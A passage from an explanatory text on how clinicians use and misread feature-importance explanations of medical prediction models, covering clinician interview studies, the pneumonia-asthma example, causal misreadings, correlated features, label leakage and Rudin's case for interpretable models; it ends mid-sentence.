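A global explanation describes how a model behaves across patients, and a local explanation accounts for one patient's prediction. The two can rank different features highest even when the model is a simple sum. In the clinic described earlier, patients have an average PHQ-9 score of 17 and an average of 1.5 failed drugs, and 40% are unemployed. Suppose that equal numbers of patients have zero, one, two and three failed drugs, and that PHQ-9 scores differ from the mean by an average of 4 points. The table compares the typical size of each feature's contribution to the log-odds with its contribution for a patient who has a PHQ-9 score of 27, two failed drugs and a job.

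| | Average size across the clinic | This patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed antidepressants | 0.70 | −0.35 |
| PHQ-9 score | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| Employment | 0.24 | +0.20 |

Her predicted chance of remission is 14%, mainly because of her severe symptoms. A doctor who knew only that failed drugs matter most in this model would probably give her the wrong main reason. The global ranking also depends on who attends the clinic. If every patient had tried exactly one drug, failed drugs would explain none of the differences between them and would drop to the bottom of the ranking, even with the same formula.

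A doctor can also understand an explanation without understanding the model. For example, a doctor might read a chart of Shapley values correctly and still be unable to tell which of the two models described earlier produced it. Researchers who ask clinicians whether an explanation was clear are therefore not testing their knowledge of the model.

### What clinicians ask for

CONCERN, a model used at two American hospitals, predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. It relies on nurses' records, because nurses write and measure differently when a patient worries them. Clinicians see a green, yellow or red circle. If they click it, a dashboard shows five categories of features, such as the content of nursing notes and "vital sign frequency", and the importance of each for that patient. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), Schwartz,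 George and colleagues interviewed eight nurses, eight doctors and a physician assistant who worked with CONCERN.

The participants wanted global explanations as well as local ones. One doctor asked which words the program looks for, how many notes it reads and what "vital sign frequency" means. The dashboard already named and ranked this feature, but the doctor didn't know how it was measured. It measures how often staff record vital signs, so it can be high even when the vital signs are normal. Another doctor remembered a patient whom the dashboard had marked yellow only because the care required a lot of documentation. A nurse doubted that the frequency of notes could predict anything, since she wrote one per shift whatever happened. Some nurses said they had changed, or would change, their documentation to make the colour match their own impression of the patient. If many did so, the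 features would no longer mean what they did in the model's training data.

Many participants also wanted to know which single feature or value had turned a patient yellow or red. Schwartz and colleagues reply that many models do not allow such a simplification, and that it would be wrong to read the answer as a cause. For example, if a score is just above the cut-off for yellow, removing any one of several features might bring it back to green, so no single one is the reason. Other participants needed little detail because they treated the colour as one more piece of information. Nobody asked for accuracy figures until the interviewer raised the subject, although some wanted published evidence that the model helped patients. They mostly judged CONCERN by whether it agreed with their own view of the patient. Participants knew the interviewer was on the CONCERN team, which may have made them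 more polite about the model.

Clinicians may lack even a general understanding of a model that is simple enough to be interpretable, meaning that a person could follow its calculation. One example is Q-ADDS, which hospitals in Queensland use. It turns a single set of vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more, and higher scores trigger more urgent responses. For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane. Despite their training, nurses complained that nobody at the hospital seemed to understand how Q-ADDS produced its scores.

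The doctors in Brisbane wanted to see the relative size and direction of each feature's effect, perhaps in colour, on the same screen as the patient's medication and recent trends. Several complaints were about information that Q-ADDS leaves out, including a patient's illnesses, drugs and usual readings. A junior doctor described being woken about a patient whose systolic blood pressure was normally 95 and had dropped to 89, just below the alert threshold of 90. Staff also record pain and urine output on the same chart, so a nurse could easily assume that these affect the score, but they don't. Some participants wanted to change a threshold and see how the score changed. They were also interested in models that explain why a patient is deteriorating, though Blythe and colleagues note that most risk models cannot do this.

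Clinicians also use features to check the data. Zheng, Ohde and colleagues interviewed 14 clinicians about a planned tool to predict asthma attacks in children (*Clinical Needs Assessment of a Machine Learning–Based Asthma Management Tool*, 2024). The clinicians wanted the tool to flag the main features behind a child's risk, such as hospital visits or the need for oral steroids. One wanted to see the individual data points because the electronic record is sometimes wrong. A ranking of features would not be enough to catch such errors, since the clinician needs to see the value the model used.

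*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 22 studies of what health professionals want from medical AI and concluded that local explanation matters most to them. Twelve studies stressed it, and eleven mentioned which features went into a result and how important they were. Participants also asked how certain the result was and whether the model had seen similar cases. Six studies raised global explanation, including when a model is likely to fail. Bakumenko and colleagues cite research in which clinicians expected to see both what matters for an individual patient and what matters in general.

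The review supports the view that clinicians are interested in key features, but it counts how many studies raised a topic, not how many clinicians cared about it or how much. Seventeen of the studies were purely qualitative, one of the few surveys had six participants, and some samples included software developers or policy makers. Clinicians also disagreed with one another. One doctor quoted in the review was content to know what a model was based on and which parameters it included, and did not need to see them for each prediction.

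### Self-rated understanding in 39 nurses and physicians

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of explanation for a real neural network. The network uses 55 features, many recorded repeatedly during a hospital stay, to predict whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers trained it on 284,302 admissions. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems completed the study's survey.

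Each participant worked through five cases, which the researchers had created by altering real patients' records. The model placed all five patients in the top 5% for risk. Participants first looked at a table of the patient's measurements and ranked the five features that they thought most indicated danger. They then saw three explanations, one at a time and in random order:

- An attribution chart, made with integrated gradients, marked how much each measurement had raised or lowered the predicted risk. It displayed between five and seven features.
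- A counterfactual chart showed how a few measurements would have to differ for the patient to leave the top 5%, for example a lower heart rate and a higher blood pressure.
- A rule listed conditions, such as lactate above 1.4 and a heart rate above 92, that together would almost always keep the patient in the top 5%, whatever the other measurements were.

After each explanation, participants could revise their ranking. They also rated three statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree): that the explanation increased their trust in the model's predictions, that it increased their understanding of how the model makes them, and that they understood the explanation. The table gives the average ratings.

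| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increased trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking of features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions did better on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the case and the participant's role. The differences were small, and all the averages on the three rating scales were between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". When participants rated each type of explanation again at the end of the survey, attributions no longer did significantly better on trust or either kind of understanding.

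Participants had a clearer preference for short explanations. Thirty of the 39 wanted to see only the top few features with their importance values. For rules, 32 of 38 preferred a short list of conditions. Eighteen participants wanted more than one type of explanation together. Of the 23 who commented on counterfactuals, 15 were negative. Physicians rated explanations as more important after using them (their average rose from 1.50 to 1.89), while the nurses' average stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians make more of the decisions for which reasons are useful, whereas nurses more often follow set protocols.

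Brown and colleagues base their conclusion that clinicians understand all three types of explanation on the clinicians' own reports. They did not ask participants to demonstrate their understanding, for instance by predicting what the model would do if the patient's heart rate fell, and they acknowledge that self-reports may not match objective measures. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people often think they understand more than they can show on a task. In Brown and colleagues' study, participants who already trusted machine learning found the explanations easier to understand, so the ratings may partly reflect attitude. The attribution chart also used an unusual scale, on which a value of 4.5 meant 4.5 standard deviations above the average contribution of all the other measurements. A participant could find the chart clear because the tall bars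 stood out, without knowing that their heights do not correspond to percentage points of risk.

The changes in ranking are the study's only measure of what participants did. On average, an explanation led them to change the rank of 0.68 features. But they were ranking the features they themselves considered important for the patient, so a nurse who knew exactly what the model relied on and disagreed with it would have changed nothing. The researchers also included only 13 of the 55 features in the table of measurements. They chose these because they appeared in the explanations, so participants had little chance to rank any others.

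*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many questionnaire items such as "Explanations are easily understandable", but also a more direct test called "error in understanding", which is the difference between a feature's importance in the model and the importance a user attributes to it after seeing the explanation. Brown and colleagues could have used something similar by asking participants to rank the features by how important they thought each one was to the model. Testing whether participants understood the direction and size of a feature's effect would take another question. For the invented model, a researcher could ask what would happen to the 29% if the patient found a job. A doctor who answered that it would rise to about 40% would show that she understood what employment does in the model, even if she couldn't write down the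 formula.

Some evidence from computer simulations suggests that this fuller information helps. *CoAX* (2026) simulated users learning how a model predicts wine quality. Without an explanation, they understood the model less well as the number of attributes grew. Importance scores reduced this decline, and attributions, which usually also show the direction of each attribute's effect, helped more. The experiments involved neither patients nor clinicians, so they are at most a reason to try the comparison in a hospital.

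### Summarising a random forest to a stated precision

If clinicians see only the top few features, they also need to know how much of the model those features account for. Wongvibulsin, Wu and Zeger (2020), in *Improving Clinical Translation of Machine Learning Approaches Through Clinician-Tailored Visual Displays*, describe a way to measure this. Their data came from 382 heart patients, 75 of whom died suddenly or had a dangerous heart rhythm that an implanted defibrillator had to treat. They first trained a random forest to predict this outcome from dozens of features. They then approximated the forest with a single decision tree, fitted to its predictions, and measured the tree's fidelity:

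> R² = 1 − Σ(sᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

Here pᵢ is the forest's prediction for patient i, sᵢ is the tree's, and p̄ is the average of the forest's predictions. An R² of 1 means the tree matches the forest exactly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting the average for every patient. A developer can choose a value in advance and grow the tree until its R² reaches that value. If only a very large tree can reach it, the model has no faithful short summary of this kind, and clinicians should also know that.

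In this case a small tree was enough, with five features, seven splits and an R² of 0.88. Previous hospitalization for heart failure accounted for 67% of the variation in the forest's predictions, and the volume of the left ventricle for another 14%. The other three features were two measures of scarring in the heart and a marker of inflammation. The tree also shows that measurements from heart scans affect the prediction only for patients with no previous hospitalization for heart failure, which a ranked list of features would not show. Wongvibulsin and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis about the disease, but their table lists only 19 patients with such a hospitalization, which may have been too few to reveal further differences among them.

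The summary sorts all patients into eight groups and gives everyone in a group the same risk, even if the forest predicts different risks for them. The R² is also an average, so it can hide large errors for a few patients. Suppose the forest's predictions have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With an R² of 0.88, the tree is typically off by about 1.4 points if its errors are spread evenly, but the same R² could mean that it is off by about 6 points for one patient in twenty and exact for the rest. Wongvibulsin and colleagues warn that one tree may misrepresent some subgroups, and they suggest fitting separate trees, for example for men and women.

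A reader of the tree also cannot tell how the researchers measured its most important feature, hospitalization for heart failure. Their table reports it for 19 of the 75 patients who had an event and none of the 307 who did not. The zero is surprising because these patients had serious heart disease and the researchers followed them for up to eight years, but the paper does not explain it. Perhaps the table counts only admissions that came before a dangerous heart rhythm, so patients who never had such a rhythm were recorded as having no admissions. A doctor who takes the top question in the tree to mean "has this patient ever been admitted with heart failure?" may therefore be answering a different question from the one the researchers used, and the answer multiplies the predicted risk by about four.

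## How important features can be misread

A doctor can know which features most affect a model's prediction, and whether each one raises or lowers it, and still draw a false conclusion about a patient. In the best-known example, researchers noticed the problem before they used any of their models on patients.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which patients with pneumonia to admit to hospital. The models estimated each patient's probability of dying, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers still considered the neural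 networks too risky to use on patients.

Another method in the project produced if-then rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule matched the records. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. They give no figures to confirm this.

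Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia die in intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die. If every asthmatic patient in the records went to intensive care, the model will predict a 5% risk for the next one, lower than for other patients. A doctor who relies on that prediction may send her home, where her risk is 20%. Validation would not reveal the problem, because about 5% of asthmatic patients will die, as predicted, at any hospital that treats them the same way. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

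A list of key features can easily miss an error such as a model treating asthma as protective in pneumonia. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model with 46 features to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Age changed the log-odds of death by from about −0.25 in patients under 50 to 0.35 in those over 85. Suppose that asthma lowers the log-odds by 0.3 and that 6% of patients have it. Its average contribution across all patients is then only about 0.03, too small for a top-five list, although for a patient with asthma it matters about as much as being under 50. If asthma did appear on the list without a direction, most doctors would find that reassuring, since they would expect asthma to matter in pneumonia, and they would need to see the sign to notice the error.

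The project's logistic regression was interpretable, but it also learned that asthma lowered the risk. Because the researchers could see the negative weight, they could set it to zero or make it positive. How positive to make it is a matter of judgement, because the records cannot show how asthmatic patients fare without intensive care. The researchers could have dealt with asthma in the neural networks too, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they worried about errors they hadn't thought of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially aggressive treatment, and a neural network might then learn that pregnancy lowered the risk. The project therefore used logistic regression.

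People can miss a misleading pattern even when the model is readable. In the 2015 model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, like asthma, lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as with asthma. They say the original project had not recognised either pattern, even though its researchers had interpretable models and already knew about asthma. Surprise is also an unreliable guide to what needs correcting. The 2015 model predicted the highest risk among cancer patients for the youngest. Caruana and colleagues accept this pattern, which they attribute to the difference between childhood and adult cancers, but they doubt the one for chest pain. Both judgements may be right, but they rest on what seemed medically plausible, and neither is tested in the paper.

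### From a prediction to a cause

When a doctor changes "unemployed" to "employed" in the invented model, the prediction for the patient in the consultation rises from 29% to 40%. The model's developers compared people who had jobs with other people who did not, and did not follow anyone from unemployment into work, so the doctor cannot conclude that finding work would raise the patient's chance of remission by 11 percentage points. The two groups may also have differed in income, housing or how long they had been ill. Unemployment may be a proxy, a feature that predicts an outcome because it goes along with a cause, without being the cause. For example, if the patient lost her job because of depression, her unemployment partly reflects how ill she has been, which a new job would not change.

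Unemployment is associated with worse outcomes after treatment for depression. *Socioeconomic Indicators of Treatment Prognosis for Adults With Depression* (Buckman, Saunders et al., 2022) pooled nine British trials with 4,864 patients. Three to four months after starting treatment, unemployed patients had symptom scores 47.3% higher than employed patients, whichever treatment they received. The difference fell to 27.6% after adjustment for age, sex, marital status and clinical features such as the severity and duration of the depression. The remaining difference could be an effect of unemployment or of something the trials did not measure. The "unemployed" group also included people who were out of work because of ill health, so part of the difference may be due to their illnesses. Buckman and colleagues suggest that help with employment may make it easier for patients to benefit from treatment.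 That is a reasonable idea to test, but their data do not show how much such help would achieve.

Some developers offer doctors counterfactuals to use in advising patients. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, showed ten cardiologists and internists several kinds of explanation for predictions of heart disease. One was the statement "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". The doctors rated such statements 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness on average, and one commented, "I can tell the patient what to change". Elsewhere the paper refers to a reduction in *predicted* risk, which correctly describes what the model does. Without the word "predicted", the statement is a claim about the effect of treatment, and the paper reports no analysis that could support it. The 15% is also ambiguous, since a patient with a 20% risk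 would be left with 17% if the reduction is relative, or 5% if it is in percentage points.

Large randomised trials have shown that lowering cholesterol with statins prevents heart attacks, so the advice may well be good. The model adds nothing to that evidence, and its estimate of the size of the effect could be badly wrong. If many patients in the data had low cholesterol because their doctors had already prescribed statins to them because they were at high risk, the model would underestimate the benefit, for much the same reason that it underestimated the danger of asthma.

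Doctors easily avoid this mistake when the causal reading is absurd. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of 30-day hospital readmission, and they describe a patient whose six largest contributions to predicted risk all came from drugs, including the chemotherapy drugs etoposide and doxorubicin. Together they multiplied her predicted odds of readmission by more than four. No oncologist would conclude that she should have gone without the drugs. Work and cholesterol are easier to misread because it is plausible that changing them would help.

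Researchers increasingly warn that important features can be misread. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after assisted reproduction, cautions that the high importance of embryo quality does not show that improving it would change the chance of a birth. Yet it also recommends using its explanations to counsel patients, who are unlikely to have read that caution. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* notes that influential features may simply mark severe disease or complicated treatment.

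An interpretable model can still be misread causally. The invented model is only one line long, and the misreading comes from taking its weight of −0.5 for unemployment as a causal effect. Caruana and colleagues concede that it is tempting to interpret their models causally because they are so easy to read.

### Why both chances are low, and why drug A is ahead

Suppose the program also predicts remission on drug B, a second antidepressant, using the same formula but with a starting value of 0.6 instead of 0.8. For the last column of the table, suppose also that each failed drug lowers the log-odds on drug B by only 0.3.

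| Patient in the consultation | Drug A | Drug B | Drug B, smaller weight for failed drugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| PHQ-9 score of 20 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| One failed antidepressant | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unemployment | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Log-odds | −0.9 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| Probability of remission | 29% | 25% | 33% |

With the first version of drug B, the key features explain why both chances are low but not why drug A is ahead, because they lower the log-odds by 1.7 on either drug. The difference of 0.2 comes entirely from the starting values, which are the same for everyone, so drug A is ahead for every patient. The doctor would be wrong to say that drug A suits this patient better because her symptoms are severe, even though severity is a key feature of both predictions.

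All three features here are prognostic, meaning they predict the outcome whatever the treatment. They can still affect how much the choice of drug matters. For a patient with a PHQ-9 score of 27 and three failed drugs, drug A's advantage shrinks to just over 1 percentage point, because her chances are poor on both drugs.

In the last column, the failed drug is an effect-modifying feature, meaning that it changes the effect of one treatment relative to the other. Because of it, drug B now has the better predicted outcome for this patient, while drug A still has the better one for anyone who has not had a failed drug. A chart of drug B's prediction alone would hide this, because the failed drug makes the smallest of the three contributions. The chart would list it last, even though it is the only feature that affects the choice between the drugs.

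A feature can be prognostic in one comparison and effect-modifying in another. *The Personalized Advantage Index* uses data from a trial of antidepressant medication against cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Four features, including age and severity, predicted the outcome under both treatments, while five predicted different outcomes depending on the treatment. Unemployment, one of the five, favoured CBT. *The association between social class and the impact of treatment*, a systematic review, gives figures for what is probably the same trial. Employed patients did about equally well on either treatment, while unemployed patients improved more with cognitive therapy, by 1.19 standard deviations, which is a large difference. The confidence interval printed for that figure, 0.41 to 0.97, doesn't contain it, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

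*Predicting Optimal Outcomes in Cognitive Therapy or Interpersonal Psychotherapy for Depressed Individuals* found that having a job predicted a good outcome with both therapies. Six other features, such as cognitive problems and recent life events, predicted which therapy would work better. The study found little overlap between its features and those identified in earlier trials. This may be partly because the trials compared different treatments, but the small overlap also suggests that some of the findings are due to chance.

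Even when a model is built to choose between drugs, its most important features may not explain why it favours one drug over another. In *Analysis of Features Selected by a Deep Learning Model* (2020), Mehltretter, Rollins and colleagues used a neural network to predict each patient's chance of remission on four drug treatments. For 373 of 750 patients, no treatment had a predicted chance above the average remission rate of 34%. The researchers grouped the other 377 by the treatment with the highest prediction and counted how often each feature was among a patient's five most influential. Lack of energy, sad mood and household income were near the top in all four groups. They saw few striking differences between the groups, and suggest that the model may distinguish the treatments through combinations of features, which a ranking does not show.

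They also suggest that the prominence of energy may mean the drugs relieve tiredness better than other symptoms, but this does not follow from the ranking. The counts do not show whether a lack of energy raises or lowers the chance of remission, let alone whether patients' energy improved.

In this case, an interpretable model helps if the doctor subtracts one formula from the other. With a neural network, she could change a feature and rerun both predictions to see whether the gap between them changes. Neither method shows whether the drugs cause the gap. If doctors tended to give drug B to the patients they worried about most, drug B's lower starting value might reflect those patients rather than the drug.

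### Features that share importance or trade it

Many clinical features overlap, and when two of them carry nearly the same information, the computer can divide the weight between them in different ways. Suppose the invented model also included the doctor's rating of severity, converted to the PHQ-9 scale, and the two scores almost always agreed. The computer could leave the weight of −0.10 per point on the PHQ-9 score, give each score −0.05, or give the PHQ-9 −0.15 and the doctor's rating +0.05. All three versions would make almost the same predictions, and chance patterns in the sample might determine which one the computer produced.

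The explanations, however, would differ. In every version, severity lowers the log-odds of the patient in the consultation by 0.5. When the two scores share the weight, this appears as two contributions of −0.25, so severity seems to matter less than unemployment. In the version with +0.05, a worse rating from the doctor seems to improve the patient's chances. Both formulas are fully interpretable, so following the calculation does not prevent these misreadings. Shapley values have a similar problem. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline* acknowledges that related features may share credit in its model of coronary artery calcium.

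Overlapping features can also take up most of a list of important features, leaving little room for others. One patient in the readmission model of Caruana and colleagues had a 93% predicted chance of returning within 30 days. Four of the six features that contributed most to her prediction were counts of her inpatient stays: ever, in the last 12 months, in the last six and in the last three. A doctor might take these as four reasons when they are really one, and they leave only two places for anything about her illness.

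The reverse mistake is to conclude that a feature missing from the list doesn't matter. Mehltretter and colleagues suggest that their neural network did not use gender because its inputs already included symptoms that differ between men and women, such as aches and fatigue. Age had a strong effect in the pneumonia model, but in the readmission model it added at most about 0.03 to the log-odds. Caruana and colleagues attribute this partly to the thousands of more specific features in the readmission data, which left less for age to explain. The small effect therefore doesn't show that old patients return no more often than young ones.

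A feature's importance can also change between samples. Years of education was a key feature in models that Mehltretter and colleagues trained mainly on one large depression trial, but not in a model trained only on another trial, even though patients in the two trials had almost the same average education. The researchers conclude that even trials considered large in psychiatry may be too small or too uniform to capture such relationships. Developers can measure some of this instability by refitting a model on resampled patients. Caruana and colleagues did this 100 times for the pneumonia model and plotted the variation around each curve. But this shows only how the curves vary with the sample. They note that the curves would also change if someone retrained the model after adding or removing a correlated feature.

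### Features that record what clinicians already suspect

The pneumonia model predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen nobody had measured. Skipping this test cannot protect anyone from pneumonia. Presumably doctors did not order the test for patients who looked well, and the model's predictions reflected their judgement.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model can predict from clinicians' actions. They used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The records list what staff ordered or gave on the first day, such as a chest X-ray or a test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, but contain no test results or vital signs. The researchers added basic facts such as age, insurance and how the patient came to be admitted, then compared their models' AUC with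 that of published models that used complete medical records.

| Outcome | First-day billing records | Complete records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The comparison is rough, because the published models came from different hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data, whereas a patient who arrived late in the evening might have only half an hour of billing data. Billing records also reveal something about the patient's condition, since a charge for an intravenous drug usually means that the patient needed it. The results therefore do not prove that models with complete records depend on clinicians' decisions, but they do show that a model can reach a high AUC without using any information that the clinicians had missed.

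When a doctor reads a list of a model's key features, "troponin" could mean that the patient's result was high or merely that someone ordered the test. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test because she suspects a dangerous condition. The result is normal and she rules the condition out, but a model that relies on the test having been ordered still predicts a high risk. She may then order more tests to explain the prediction, although it reflects only her own earlier suspicion.

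Such features aren't always a flaw. CONCERN, the early-warning system from the previous section, is designed to pick up nurses' worries. A doctor who has not seen the patient may learn something from a red circle, but the nurse who wrote the notes probably won't.

Some features record the outcome itself. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict death in hospital from the diagnosis codes of the same stay. Hospitals finalise these codes only after the patient has left. All three models had an AUC of at least 0.97, and their most influential features included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. The researchers also reviewed published models built on the same family of public databases. Of the 92 that predicted events during a hospital stay, 37 used diagnosis codes from that same stay.

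Here the list of key features is enough to expose the error, because anyone who reads "brain death" can see that the prediction comes too late. Using an interpretable model would not have prevented it, since logistic regression had the highest AUC of the three models and the same fault. The problem is harder to spot with other features of this kind. Acute respiratory failure was near the top in both of the more complex models, and a doctor would expect it to predict death, so she has to know when the code enters the record to see the problem. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the similar example of a sepsis model trained on data that include the start of antibiotics, which can reveal that doctors have already recognised the infection.

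### What a doctor can check and what needs data

A doctor seeing the patient can look for signs of each of these errors if the program shows whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction and lets her change the inputs. However, she usually cannot find out whether an error she suspects is real.

| Possible error | What the doctor can check | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A feature looks protective because of the care that patients with it receive | Its direction, and whether such patients usually get extra treatment | Outcomes of comparable patients who did not get that treatment |
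| Changing a feature would not change the outcome | Whether anyone can change it, and what usually goes along with it | A trial of the change, for example of help with finding work |
| A key feature has no bearing on the choice of drug | Whether changing it alters the gap between the two predictions | A randomised trial comparing the drugs in patients with and without the feature |
| Several features reflect the same fact, or one stands in for another | Whether the listed features normally occur together | Refitting the model on other patients and with other sets of features |
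| A feature repeats a clinician's suspicion | Whether it records an order or a result, and when staff enter it | A comparison with a model that has only the clinicians' actions |

Some of this evidence will never exist, because no ethics committee would let researchers choose asthmatic patients with pneumonia at random and send them home. Caruana and colleagues point out that developers usually have to work with data from ordinary care. Developers can sometimes learn more by comparing hospitals that treat similar patients differently, but those hospitals may differ in other ways too.

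Trials routinely randomise patients between two antidepressants, but they have to be large to find effect-modifying features. Suppose 400 patients are enough to detect a certain average difference between drugs A and B, and half of them have already had a drug fail. The comparison within each half uses only 200 patients, so its variance is twice as large. To test whether the earlier failure changes the difference between A and B, researchers have to subtract one comparison from the other, which doubles the variance again. They would therefore need about 1,600 patients to detect an effect modification of the same size, and more for a smaller one. Until someone runs such a trial, the doctor can see that a failed drug puts drug B ahead in the last version of the formulas, but she can't know whether it does for her patient.

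## Whether a clinician may rely on a model that cannot be interpreted

The doctor can't know whether drug B is better for her patient, but she still has to recommend something. Suppose her program's predictions come from a neural network with 200 features, and researchers have tested it on several thousand patients with good results. If she lets the 29% change her recommendation, she is relying on a calculation that nobody can follow. Whether she may do so depends on what makes a doctor's reliance responsible, and the three positions differ on that.

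### Answering for a decision

The argument for interpretable models has three premises:

- The doctor answers for the treatment she recommends.
- To answer for it, she must be able to check the reasoning behind it in this patient's case.
- Only an interpretable model allows that check.

If all three are true, she should not rely on the neural network, however well it did in tests.

Almost everyone agrees that a doctor is responsible for her recommendation, but the company that built the model and the hospital that bought it share that responsibility. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, complains that companies profit from opaque models without necessarily being responsible for the quality of individual predictions. That leaves more of the responsibility with the doctor, who has the least opportunity to test the model. It could also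 be a reason to hold the company and the hospital more responsible instead of expecting every doctor to test the model.

The claim that she must be able to check the reasoning is more doubtful. Doctors regularly answer for decisions based on results they could not reproduce. Grote (2023) points out in *The Allure of Simplicity* that very few people, and certainly not most clinicians, can explain how ultrasound or computed tomography works. A doctor who acts on a scan answers for having good grounds to trust the scanner and for what she does with the image. A defender of the premise can reply that a doctor weighs a scan or a potassium level along with other facts, whereas the 29% already combines the patient's severity, history and circumstances. If the model weighted these badly, the doctor could not discover the error by reasoning carefully from the number.

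Rudin adds that decisions often depend on facts outside the database. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. The score doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. A doctor whose patient drinks heavily has the same problem if the model has no input for alcohol. But a judge or doctor can find such a gap by checking a list of the model's inputs, even if they can't follow the calculation.

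Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, bases the duty on what a doctor owes the patient. Even if a model is reliable, he argues, a doctor who cannot explain her decisions gives less effective and less respectful care. He would allow black boxes only for patients in dire straits, or as a "co-pilot" whose output the doctor can confirm independently, as a writer can confirm a spellchecker's corrections. The second exception covers a program that marks a possible fracture on an X-ray, but not the 29% prediction, which the doctor has no way to confirm today. Chan's rule would therefore exclude opaque predictions from most consultations about antidepressants.

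However, a doctor can sometimes explain a decision without explaining every calculation behind it. She could tell her patient that she suggests drug A because it suits the patient's other medication, because the patient wants to avoid weight gain, and because a program with a good record gives it a slightly better chance. Only the last reason is opaque. Chan's objection is much stronger if the program's ranking is the only reason the doctor can offer.

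### Whether only an interpretable model allows a check

The remaining premise excludes post hoc explanations. Like Babic and colleagues, Rudin argues that an explanation cannot match a black box perfectly. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, she writes, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust any of the explanations. This is too strict as a general rule, since doctors use many tests that are wrong more than 10% of the time. But they usually know how often such a test is wrong and can order another.

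Rudin has a better argument against treating agreement between two models' predictions as proof that one explains the other. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. In her datasets both features are correlated with race, so a second model that uses race could reproduce many of the original model's predictions. Using the second model as an explanation would then imply that someone is likely to be arrested because he is black, although the original model was never given his race. Rudin believes that journalists at ProPublica made this mistake when they concluded from their own model that COMPAS depended on race. She suggests calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

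An accurate explanation may also give too little detail to check the model's reasoning. Rudin shows two heat maps of a photograph of a dog, which highlight the parts of the image that influenced a neural network. One map shows the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute, but they look nearly the same. Someone who saw only the first might think that the network had recognised the dog for sensible reasons.

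These arguments show that post hoc explanations often fail to provide a check, but not that interpretable models succeed in practice. Grote cites research in which people struggled to find glitches even in quite simple interpretable models because they had too much information to take in. The pneumonia researchers overlooked strange patterns in models they could read, even though they had far more time than a doctor has in a consultation. A readable model does give somebody the chance to inspect it, and that person may be a hospital statistician working long before any patient arrives.

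One advantage of a short model is that a doctor can check its inputs herself. COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, more than half of all assessments will contain at least one mistake. If the errors are independent, the figure would be 87% with 200 features and 3% with the three in the invented model of remission. A doctor can confirm three entries with a patient in less than a minute, but nobody can confirm 200, although one mistake among that many may change the prediction very little.

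### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Interpretable models may be easier to check, but insisting on them could harm patients if they are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with a row for each patient and a column for each feature. She says that once such data are well prepared, complex methods such as neural networks and boosted trees often do not differ significantly in performance from much simpler ones.

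Part of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by using the models' results to find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and then improving the features. Their most accurate models in the end were sparse, meaning they used few features. Comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out this step, so they can make complexity seem more valuable than it is.

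Rudin also describes methods that search directly for short models. They look for the model that makes this sum as small as possible:

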